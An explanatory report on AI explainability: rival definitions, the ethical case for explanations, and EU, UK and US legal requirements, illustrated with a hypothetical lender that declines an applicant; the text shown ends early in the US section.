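# Explainability requirements for AI systems and how organisations assess explanations

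## What explainability means and who asks for explanations

Explainability is the extent to which somebody can explain to a person why an AI system produced a particular output. Older software was usually easy to explain. A bank that scored borrowers with a hand-written formula could point to the line of the formula that led it to reject an application. Machine learning models are harder to explain because an algorithm fits them to data and nobody writes their rules down. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, compare a simple model to a straight line on a chart and a learned one to a curve with bends and jumps. The curve can follow the facts more closely, but it is much harder to describe. The largest models contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and even their builders cannot trace an output back through them to a reason.

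Ethical guidelines, laws and risk rules require explanations for the people who build, check or use an AI system and for the people it affects. An organisation that runs such a system has to work out which explanations it must give each group and whether the ones it gives are any good.

This report uses the same made-up example throughout, a lender that grants 50,000 loans a year. A model predicts each applicant's risk of default, meaning the chance of failing to repay, and the lender declines anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. One applicant has a low income and high debts. The model predicts a 30% risk, so the lender declines the application.

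### Rival definitions

Someone looking into that 30% might want to know why the model gave such a high figure, for example because the applicant's debts are large for their income. Or they might want to know how the model turns an application form into a percentage, which is a question about its inner workings. Official bodies disagree about which of these questions "explainability" refers to.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper for financial regulators from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. It defines explainability as the extent to which a human can be given the reasons for a model's output (the "why"), and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings (the "how"). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance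 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reverses these terms. It uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how") and interpretability for the meaning of the output in its context (the "why"). *Managing explanations* acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

Other authorities use variant definitions, several of which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect. US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted, focuses on the people affected by an outcome, who should be able to understand how it came about. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can understand a model's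 workings in non-technical terms. A lender could therefore produce a document that meets one of these definitions but not another.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), and use explainability as the umbrella term. They define a system as explainable if it lets a particular group of people understand why it behaves as it does. A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 also distinguishes explanation from interpretation, but quite differently from the FSI or NIST. In the draft, an explanation is a reason expressed in a form humans can understand, and an interpretation is the understanding a human reaches, with or without an explanation.

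Researchers have not settled the matter either. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors distinguish explainability from interpretability and others use the words interchangeably. In 10 of the 15 interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), the interviewee took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals, and participants generally saw explainability as the broader word. These answers lean towards the FSI's usage, but 15 interviews in one branch of AI are weak evidence of a consensus. From here on, this report uses both words in the FSI's senses because they suit an organisation like the lender, which may be able to say why it declined someone without being able to say how its model works inside.

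Transparency is a broader and vaguer term. It is most useful when it means openness about the fact that a system is in use, its purpose, the data its developers built it on and its limits. This is close to NIST's definition, which concerns how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. But *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency as how accessible and understandable a system's internal mechanisms are to people without a technical background, and treats explainability and interpretability as components of it. Keeping openness separate from explanation is useful in practice because the lender could be transparent, publishing a full description of its model, data and error rates, and still have nothing to tell the declined applicant about the 30%.

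Loose vocabulary is harmless for many everyday purposes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which deals with AI that analyses tissue samples, identifies three situations in which it causes problems: when someone must document evidence that a model is sound, when researchers compare methods across studies, and when a reviewer asks what a claim about a model means. For example, if an auditor working from NIST's definitions asks the lender to demonstrate explainability, a file of reasons for individual refusals may not be the right evidence. It is safest to write down the question the explanation has to answer as well as the label.

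### A matter of degree

Explainability is usually a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that supervisors judging whether a model is explainable will often conclude "yes, to a certain extent", with a threshold that depends on the context and on who is assessing.

Jung and Bracke's own experiment shows how the extent of explainability varies. They used data on 6 million UK mortgages to build a machine learning model that predicts default, then asked progressively harder questions about it. They could find what drove the prediction for a single borrower, such as the high price of the house, by testing the model from outside. They averaged over thousands of such cases to find the main drivers in general. They also compared the model with a simpler, linear one and found that the two had very similar drivers overall, with few exceptions, such as the importance of the interest rate.

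The machine learning model's mechanics were harder to explain. In the linear model, predicted risk rose with the interest rate along a straight line, while in the machine learning model it rose and fell irregularly. The hardest question was how the models would behave under new conditions, such as an interest rate of 10%, well outside the range on the chart. One can extend the linear model's line to such cases, but one has to test the machine learning model on them. The machine learning model was therefore fairly explainable when the question was about one borrower, and a good deal less so when it was about the future.

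Explanations are limited partly by what readers can follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so a complete account of a large model would not help them understand it. In *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, staff of the FCA and the Bank of England argue for "sufficient interpretability", a balance between the benefits of machine learning and the need to understand its decisions. They add that the right balance may depend heavily on the use and on who is asking. This is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to decide what is sufficient, which is the difficult part.

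### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

An organisation can get an explanation in two broad ways. The first is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. If the lender's model were a short decision tree, anyone could follow the branch "low income, high debt" to its end and find a risk of 30%. An additive score, in which each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts points, can be read in much the same way.

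The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. The explanation might be that high debt contributed most to the applicant's 30%, or that the lender would have approved the loan if the debt had been somewhat lower. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, every inherently interpretable model is explainable, but the converse does not hold. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model works.

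A model can be open to inspection and still be hard to understand. The ISO/IEC draft splits the term "black box" into two conditions. A box is closed if outsiders can obtain only its outputs. It is opaque if its structure does not represent its decision process in a form people can understand. A model with millions of parameters is usually opaque, even when every parameter can be inspected. If the lender bought a simple points score from a supplier who kept the points secret, the score would be closed to the lender but not opaque. If the lender trained a large neural network itself, the network would be opaque but not closed to the lender.

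Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example, that an applicant scored 30% mainly because of high debt. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example, that debt relative to income affects scores more than any other factor across all applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues present this as a distinction among post hoc techniques, but it also applies to readable models. One branch of a decision tree is a local explanation, and the whole tree is a global one. Neither type can replace the other, because a factor that matters little across 50,000 loans may have decided a particular case.

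### Who asks, and what they need to do

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. The same information may therefore explain nothing to a different group. Lists of these groups vary. ISO/IEC's has ten main entries, including data providers and auditors, while Kreiterling's *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Finance* organises 24 interviews about lending and buy-now-pay-later services around retail users, advisors, developers, risk officers and regulators. At the invented lender, six audiences include most of the people who ask for explanations.

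Developers need to find and fix faults. If the 30% came from a mistyped income, or from a chance pattern the model learned from old data, an explanation ought to let a developer see it. Developers can handle technical detail, though short summaries help them too. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) found that a single rule accounted for 70% of a home equity credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, and two simple rules for up to 72%. Such rules give a data scientist a quick idea of the structure in the data and a starting point for a better model.

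The validator uses the same material to check, independently of the developers, that a model is sound and fit for its purpose, so the validator must be able to use explanations to dispute what the developers say. For a lending model, the validator asks whether the main drivers make sense for lending and whether the model would treat a nearly identical applicant in the same way. Under a 2023 draft guideline from Canada's financial supervisor, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validation should also ensure that the relevant stakeholders can understand the model.

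A manager has to decide whether to adopt, restrict or withdraw a model, and is accountable for the result. Jung and Bracke suggest that a bank manager will want to know how a credit model works in general and how it differs from the older, simpler version it would replace. Under many of the guidelines for banks, directors and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them, which takes more than approving a chart of the top ten factors.

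A loan officer reviewing an application has to decide how far to rely on the score. An explanation should let front-line staff notice when something is wrong and refer the case to someone who can review it. Under US supervisory guidance, business areas that use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs do not seem to make sense. Davis and colleagues propose showing loan officers comparable past borrowers, a form of explanation that requires no knowledge of statistics.

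The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom an organisation uses a system's output. Affected people need to be able to check the facts behind a decision, contest it if it is wrong, and learn what they could change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that technical accounts may not work for ordinary consumers, and that telling them what would have led to approval may be more useful. Davis and colleagues generated suggestions of this kind for 99% of the people in their test data, using constraints to keep the suggestions practical, but that figure gives little indication of how many of those people could have followed one.

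Regulators must be able to tell whether the lender is obeying the rules, including those against unlawful discrimination, and whether its model would hold up in bad times. Davis and colleagues devised stress tests for regulators, which run a model through extreme scenarios, and a way to investigate fairness. They acknowledged that the public data were too limited for definitive answers. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to their own employees or to outsiders such as clients and auditors.

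If the lender buys its model, the developers work for another organisation. The seller is then the system's provider, and the lender is its deployer. NIST warns that a developer may not be open with a deployer about how it measured the risks. The applicant and the regulator will still bring their questions to the lender.

### What a risk framework is

Organisations commonly handle such demands through a risk framework, a standing set of rules for which systems they will use and on what conditions. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The framework starts with an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, because the organisation can't check a system it hasn't recorded. Each system is then assigned a risk tier, which determines how strictly the organisation checks it. The lender's credit model would belong near the top, since it determines who gets a loan, while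 a tool that sorts internal post would belong near the bottom. The organisation then applies controls, which are measures that reduce the risk, such as independent validation or human review of scores close to the 20% line. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. At the lender, it includes the chance that some applicants will receive a wrong decision or a misleading reason for it. The last step is sign-off, in which a responsible person accepts the residual risk on the organisation's behalf or refuses to. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, but expects executive leadership to take responsibility for the decision.

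Banks and insurers already have policies, called model risk management, for approving, checking and monitoring the models they rely on. They typically rate a model's risk by how much depends on it, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are and how it could affect customers. An opaque model in an important role therefore tends to get a high rating and more frequent and intensive checks, many of which depend on somebody being able to explain the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability becomes more relevant for the models that lack it.

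## Why explainability is treated as an ethical principle

Model risk management gives the lender a practical reason to want explanations, since staff cannot easily control a model that none of them understands. Under the ethical codes that governments, companies and expert groups have written for AI, the lender also owes explanations to other people, including applicants it declines. The codes are more consistent about this duty than about what an explanation should contain or why people should have one.

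### How the principle entered the codes

Medical ethicists commonly work from four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, applied these to AI and proposed a fifth, explicability. According to EISMD's summary of the project, *AI4People’s Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, they needed a fifth principle because AI raises new ethical problems.

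*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares six prominent statements of AI ethics, including the Montreal Declaration and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. Much of the material in their 47 principles fits under the four principles of medical ethics. But all six documents also call for people to be able to understand AI systems and hold somebody to account for them, under names ranging from "transparency" to "intelligibility". The paper therefore adds a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how an AI system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

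Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. People cannot sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they have some idea how it would decide. When something goes badly wrong, finding the person responsible requires knowing why it happened. This account treats explicability as valuable as a means, so one could object that it is not a separate principle but part of what the other four already require. An organisation does not need to settle that dispute, but it does need to know which purpose an explanation is supposed to serve, because different purposes call for different explanations.

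Six documents are a small sample, and Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all of them came from global initiatives or Western democracies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 guidelines for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found that 73 called for transparency, more than called for any other principle. This doesn't quite show near-unanimous support for explanations, though it is often quoted as if it did. The category also included disclosure and communication, so a guideline could count towards the 73 by asking companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Jobin and colleagues also reported substantial disagreement about what the shared principles mean, why they matter and to whom they apply.

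### What the main codes ask for

The differences show up in the wording. None of the codes below is law, though several have influenced laws.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission made explicability one of four ethical principles in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group derived seven requirements from these principles. Under one of them, transparency, it asked organisations to explain both their systems and the systems' decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". The group accepted that an opaque model's outputs cannot always be explained, and for such cases it suggested other measures, such as keeping records that an auditor can trace. It later turned the requirements into a checklist for organisations.

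The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) originally said that people adversely affected by an AI system, such as a declined applicant, should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In 2024 the OECD separated understanding an output from challenging it. Organisations should now give plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic so that everyone affected can understand the output, but only "where feasible and useful". They should also provide information that lets people challenge an output, but the text no longer specifies what that information is.

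The revision therefore extends plain explanations to more people while making them easier to withhold. A lender could argue that a list of factors was not feasible for its model and offer the applicant some other basis for a challenge. But the OECD's own commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, still treats explanations largely as a way for people to contest outcomes. It says an explanation may consist of the main or determining factors, or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. It also warns that explainability can reduce accuracy, weaken privacy or security, and burden small firms.

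UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a more demanding recommendation in 2021. It defines explainability as insight into a system's outcomes and into the workings of "each algorithmic building block", which no one can currently provide for a large neural network. It says a meaningful explanation should accompany a decision when the application's effects on someone are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. People should also have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and freedoms, and be able to put their case to a named member of staff who can correct the result. UNESCO raises the possibility of releasing code or datasets where human rights are under serious threat, whereas the OECD says transparency does not generally extend that far.

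*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), published by the Australian Government, sets out explanation, challenge and responsibility as three separate principles. The explainability principle covers the key factors in a decision and lists audiences including users, accident investigators and courts. Under the contestability principle, people need enough access to the information the algorithm had, and to the inferences it drew, to challenge a decision effectively. This separation is useful because a lender can explain a refusal clearly without giving the applicant anyone to complain to. In October 2025 the government moved to *Guidance for AI Adoption* (NAIC, 2025), a simpler set of six practices from its National AI Centre, where explainability falls under "share essential information".

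Nearly all these texts contain an escape clause, such as "appropriate to the context". Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, offers a way to read such clauses without letting them nullify the principle. He treats explicability as a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a good enough reason outweighs it. Keeping a promise is a duty of this kind. One may break a promise to meet a friend in order to help at an accident, but not because something more amusing has come up. Cheon thinks accuracy can outweigh explicability in medical diagnosis, and speed can do so in an emergency. Privacy may also justify saying less, such as when a full explanation to a job applicant would reveal sensitive information.

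On this reading, a lender that fails to explain a decision has to justify that failure by showing what the opaque model achieves and why that matters more than the applicant's explanation. Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. That condition would be hard to meet in lending, since the missing explanation harms declined applicants while much of the benefit goes to approved ones.

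### Five reasons to owe someone an explanation

The codes tend to give several justifications for explainability without distinguishing them. These justifications rest on different premises, so a lender can accept one without accepting the rest.

Respect for persons is the most general reason for treating explainability as an ethical principle. People can understand reasons and respond to them, so an organisation that judges someone without giving reasons ignores that ability and treats the person as an item to be sorted. It therefore owes them reasons. It is doubtful that withholding reasons is always disrespectful, because a lottery doesn't insult the losers by giving them no reasons. The argument works better when a decision assesses the person, and Cheon limits his proposed duty to cases in which an algorithm judges someone's capacities, character or other properties in a way that affects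 their life, as a credit score does. Respect requires a true account of the grounds for the particular decision and some reason why those grounds are fair. The applicant should therefore be told both that debt contributed most to the 30% and that people with high debts for their income fail to repay more often.

The argument from contestability is that people need explanations to challenge decisions about them, whatever one's view of dignity. Organisations make mistakes, sometimes about the facts and sometimes about which facts should count. The affected person is often the best placed to notice a factual mistake and has the strongest motive to correct it, but cannot dispute undisclosed grounds, so the organisation should disclose them. The person needs a local explanation that includes the actual values the model used. It must also match what the model did, since an applicant who disputes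 the wrong factor will not address the actual reason for the decision. Contestability also requires someone who will consider the appeal. An explanation may show respect for the person without an appeal process, but it does not let them contest the decision.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations, based on their need to plan. People live under institutions that have power over them and that they did not choose and cannot easily leave. To look after themselves there, they need what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide and to pursue those interests within the institution's rules. They cannot do this if the rules are opaque. She holds that explanations protect this ability without imposing an excessive burden.

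This argument supports explanations before a decision as well as after it. Someone who plans to apply for a loan next year needs a global explanation now, describing in general terms what the lender looks for and why. After a refusal, they need to know how the rules applied to them, and the most useful form is often a counterfactual explanation, such as how much lower their debts would have to be. Unlike the other arguments, this one also requires the rules to stay stable. If the lender retrains its model every month, an applicant may follow its advice for a year and then find that the advice no longer applies. The argument's strength depends on its first premise, so it is strong for a tax office but weaker for one lender among twenty, unless the others use much the same model.

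The argument from accountability concerns the people inside the organisation. Somebody must answer for a decision that harms a person, and they cannot properly do so without knowing its basis. Cheon gives the example of a doctor whose software reports skin cancer without giving a reason. If the doctor doesn't know how the software works or when to rely on it, it is hard to see how she can take responsibility for what she tells the patient. The same applies to a loan officer who signs a refusal. This argument justifies explanations for the staff and managers who use a model, which the applicant might never see. These explanations would cover the model's limits, the situations in which it is likely to fail, and the reasons for individual outputs.

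The remaining justification is that explanations help detect error and bias. A model can learn patterns that hold only in old data, or use a fact such as a postcode as a stand-in for race. Average accuracy can conceal both faults, so developers and validators should examine what drives the model's outputs, which can expose them. They need technical explanations, gathered over thousands of cases and compared between groups. This justification depends more on evidence than the others do, because it would no longer hold if another test found the same faults more reliably. Cheon doubts that developers need explicability to build a reliable system, although he accepts that it helps them find errors.

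### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose the lender's records show that the declined applicant has debts of £18,000, including a £6,000 car loan that they paid off last year. The lender writes that it would have approved the application if the debts had been £5,000 lower. This is correct about the model and gives the applicant a target to plan around, but it does not help them contest the decision, because the letter does not mention the £18,000 and they have no way to spot the error. They may spend a year paying off £5,000 when their true debts were already low enough.

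A letter listing the figures the model used, including debts of £18,000, would let the applicant find the mistake quickly. But if the figures had been correct, the applicant would not have learned from the letter how much debt to pay off before reapplying.

Suppose the model also gives weight to the time of day people apply, because those who applied at 3 a.m. have tended to default, and the lender discloses this in its letter. The applicant can check the recorded time and plan to apply at noon in future. But the applicant could not be expected to accept the time of day as a fair reason for refusing a loan, so the letter fails the test of respect. A validator also could not learn from any of these letters, however well written, whether the model turns down women more often than men with the same finances. The validator would have to compare many cases to find out.

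An organisation that says its explanations are "adequate" should therefore be able to say which of these purposes they are adequate for.

### Objections and replies

Some philosophers doubt that explainability belongs in the codes. Scott Robbins argued in a 2019 paper that the principle is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it might do, not on what made it. A refused loan calls for reasons whether a model or a clerk refused it. Many AI systems make no such decisions, he argues, and a general rule that AI must be explicable would deprive people of useful tools for no benefit.

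This seems right, and Cheon largely accepts it. His duty to explain applies only in morally significant situations, and he does not think anyone had a duty to explain AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This limit does not weaken the loan applicant's claim to an explanation, because being refused a loan is plainly significant. It does mean that the lender should decide what explanations it owes based on what each system is used for. The lender also has to consider the tool itself, which may make it impossible to give the reasons a decision calls for.

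Robbins makes a more ambitious argument. He says an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and an organisation that knows this could write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. The last step does not follow, because a lender may know that debt is a fair ground for refusal and religion is not, without knowing how much weight to give debt at each level of income. It can use machine learning to estimate those weights from past loans, then use explanations to check that the model does not rely on improper grounds.

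Robbins also holds that explanations should go to whoever uses the algorithm. He gives the example of loan applicants who are told they were rejected because their debt was too high for their income. Most could not judge whether that was a proper ground for rejection, so the explanation would give them no real control over the decision. Cheon replies that Robbins has assumed control over the decision to be the only purpose of an explanation. Explanations also help affected people judge whether their trust in a system is warranted, and are still needed for this even though people may need further information too. A simpler reply is that applicants can recognise some errors without training in credit risk, such as the lender counting a loan they have already repaid.

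Also in 2019, the bioethicist Alex John London based his objection on medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still not certain why lithium steadies mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, showing that something works can matter more than explaining how. On this view, it would be a mistake to replace an accurate diagnostic model with a less accurate one merely because people can explain the second.

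Cheon agrees that nobody need explain how a pill works if researchers have shown that it is safe and effective and doctors know when to use it. But he denies that the same goes for decisions in which people are entitled to a fair process. In his view, trustworthiness requires both competence and responsiveness to the interests of the people who rely on you. A reliable model may be competent, but its reliability does not show that it reached its results fairly, and people cannot check whether a process is fair if they cannot see how it works.

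The comparison with medicine has another weakness when applied to lending. Researchers in a drug trial observe both patients who took the drug and patients who did not, but a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. It therefore knows much less about its model's mistakes than a good trial would reveal about a drug's. London's objection still has force against the argument from error detection, since thorough testing might find errors without an explanation. It has little force against the argument from contestability, because an applicant with a wrong debt figure on file gets no help from hearing that the model is usually right.

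John Zerilli and colleagues asked in another 2019 paper whether critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. People are poor at reporting what caused their own decisions, yet we accept a judge's decision when it is explained by the judge's beliefs and aims, without requiring an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions should be explained at a similar level, and that rules requiring an account of its internal architecture are too strict.

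This argument is largely compatible with the codes. It supports explaining why a model reached its output without explaining all of how the model works, and a lender could accept it and still owe every applicant reasons. It conflicts mainly with ambitions like UNESCO's, that people should understand each building block of an algorithm.

There are also reasons to hold a model to a somewhat higher standard of explanation than a loan officer. Other people can often make sense of an officer's decisions from the officer's training, instructions and office habits, and a manager can question the officer afterwards. Less of this context and questioning is available for a model. A model's faults can also affect more people. If one officer in a hundred is biased against self-employed applicants, those applicants have a good chance of meeting one of the other ninety-nine, whereas a model with the same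 bias will apply it to every self-employed applicant. And if human decision-makers really are allowed to give poor explanations, the standard for humans may need to change.

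## What the law requires to be explained

Ethical codes let an organisation decide which purpose its explanations should serve, but the law partly decides this for it, and does so differently in different places. The EU mostly gives people a right to ask how an organisation used their data to reach a decision. The United States requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether or not a computer was involved. What a lender must tell a declined applicant therefore depends on where it does business, and sometimes on whether the applicant knows to ask.

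### The GDPR's "meaningful information"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

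Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it has taken such a decision about them, and the organisation must then provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the same information, in almost identical wording, when the organisation collects the data.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Some scholars concluded that people could demand only general information about a system. Others derived a right to explanation from the right to contest a decision, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) recounts their arguments.

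The word "solely" caused a further difficulty, because a lender could buy a score from another company, have an employee approve the refusal and argue that neither company had made a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected much of that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the score itself can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). So if the lender had bought its 30% from an agency and nearly always followed the agency's scores, the agency would have to explain the logic to the applicant.

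### A phone contract worth €10 a month

The CJEU settled most of the argument about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority because she wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

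An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved or, according to the CJEU's press release, adequately explained why it could not. The decision did not specify what the company had to disclose, and the company claimed trade secrecy. The dispute over enforcing the decision reached the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked the CJEU in February 2022 what Article 15(1)(h) requires in practice, how anyone could check that the information was accurate, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

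The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. The Court tied this to her right under Article 22 to challenge the decision. A company cannot avoid giving the explanation because its calculations are complex.

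A company also cannot meet the duty by handing over the algorithm. Most people could not use a formula or a description of every step in the calculation, so the Court held that neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not require this method.

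The lender could probably satisfy this standard with a page of plain text. It would list the income and debts it had recorded, explain that debt relative to income raised the predicted risk most, and add that it declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The harder requirement is that the explanation describe what was "actually applied". Even a clear letter would fall short if the lender produced its reasons with a post hoc method that misdescribed the model.

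Górski reports that, under more detailed guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, organisations should explain which categories of data they used, why those categories are relevant, how they built the profile, and how they used it in the decision. Before 2025, some national courts, including a Dutch appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, required only the overall weights a system gave to each factor, according to Górski. That position is hard to maintain after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because people cannot learn from overall weights how a company used their own data.

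The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see. A trade secret therefore does not justify a blanket refusal (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Austria had a rule that generally excluded access in such cases, and datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the judgment makes it contrary to EU law. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that other laws and company practices of this kind are also due for revision. The procedure is fair but slow. CK's case concerned a €10 contract, and few people would wait three years for the CJEU's answer alone, as CK did.

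### Credit law and the AI Act

EU lenders now have a more specific duty under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal.

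The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Under Article 18(3), an assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender would therefore find it hard to defend a model that penalised people for applying at 3 a.m., even if the lender explained the penalty clearly.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds two duties, each owed to different people. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret their output, and to supply instructions that cover the systems' limits and any features that help explain their output. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A lender could invoke Article 13 against a company that sold it a model, but a loan applicant could not.

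Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human took a real part in the decision.

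Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product law. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, although many summaries describe a delay to the high-risk rules in general. Article 13, in Section 2, therefore does not apply until December 2027. Nor does Article 26(11), in Section 3, which requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them.

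Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not amend it or give it a new application date. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Going by the wording, Article 86 therefore already applies.

People may not yet be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) is a larger obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the December 2027 date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design from that date on. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) Read literally, Article 111(2) means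 that a private company using a system already in service today owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until it redesigns the system.

However, the text does not settle the matter, and a court might hold that this grace period leaves affected people's rights unchanged, because Recital 39 of the Omnibus discusses the period in terms of certification and providers' obligations.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that for credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead, so the uncertainty matters less to the lender than to a job candidate whom a recruiter rejects with the help of a CV-ranking tool. If the recruiter really made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, and Article 86 might be the candidate's only route to an explanation.

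### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to take significant decisions automatically, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

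A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, so these rules would still apply to a lender whose officer approves every refusal unread. Article 22C seems to require the lender to provide the information without waiting for a request. It does not specify what the information should contain, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The applicant can also use the UK's own Article 15 to ask for meaningful information about the logic. UK courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret those words, but it does not bind them.

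### The United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives applicants a right to the reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

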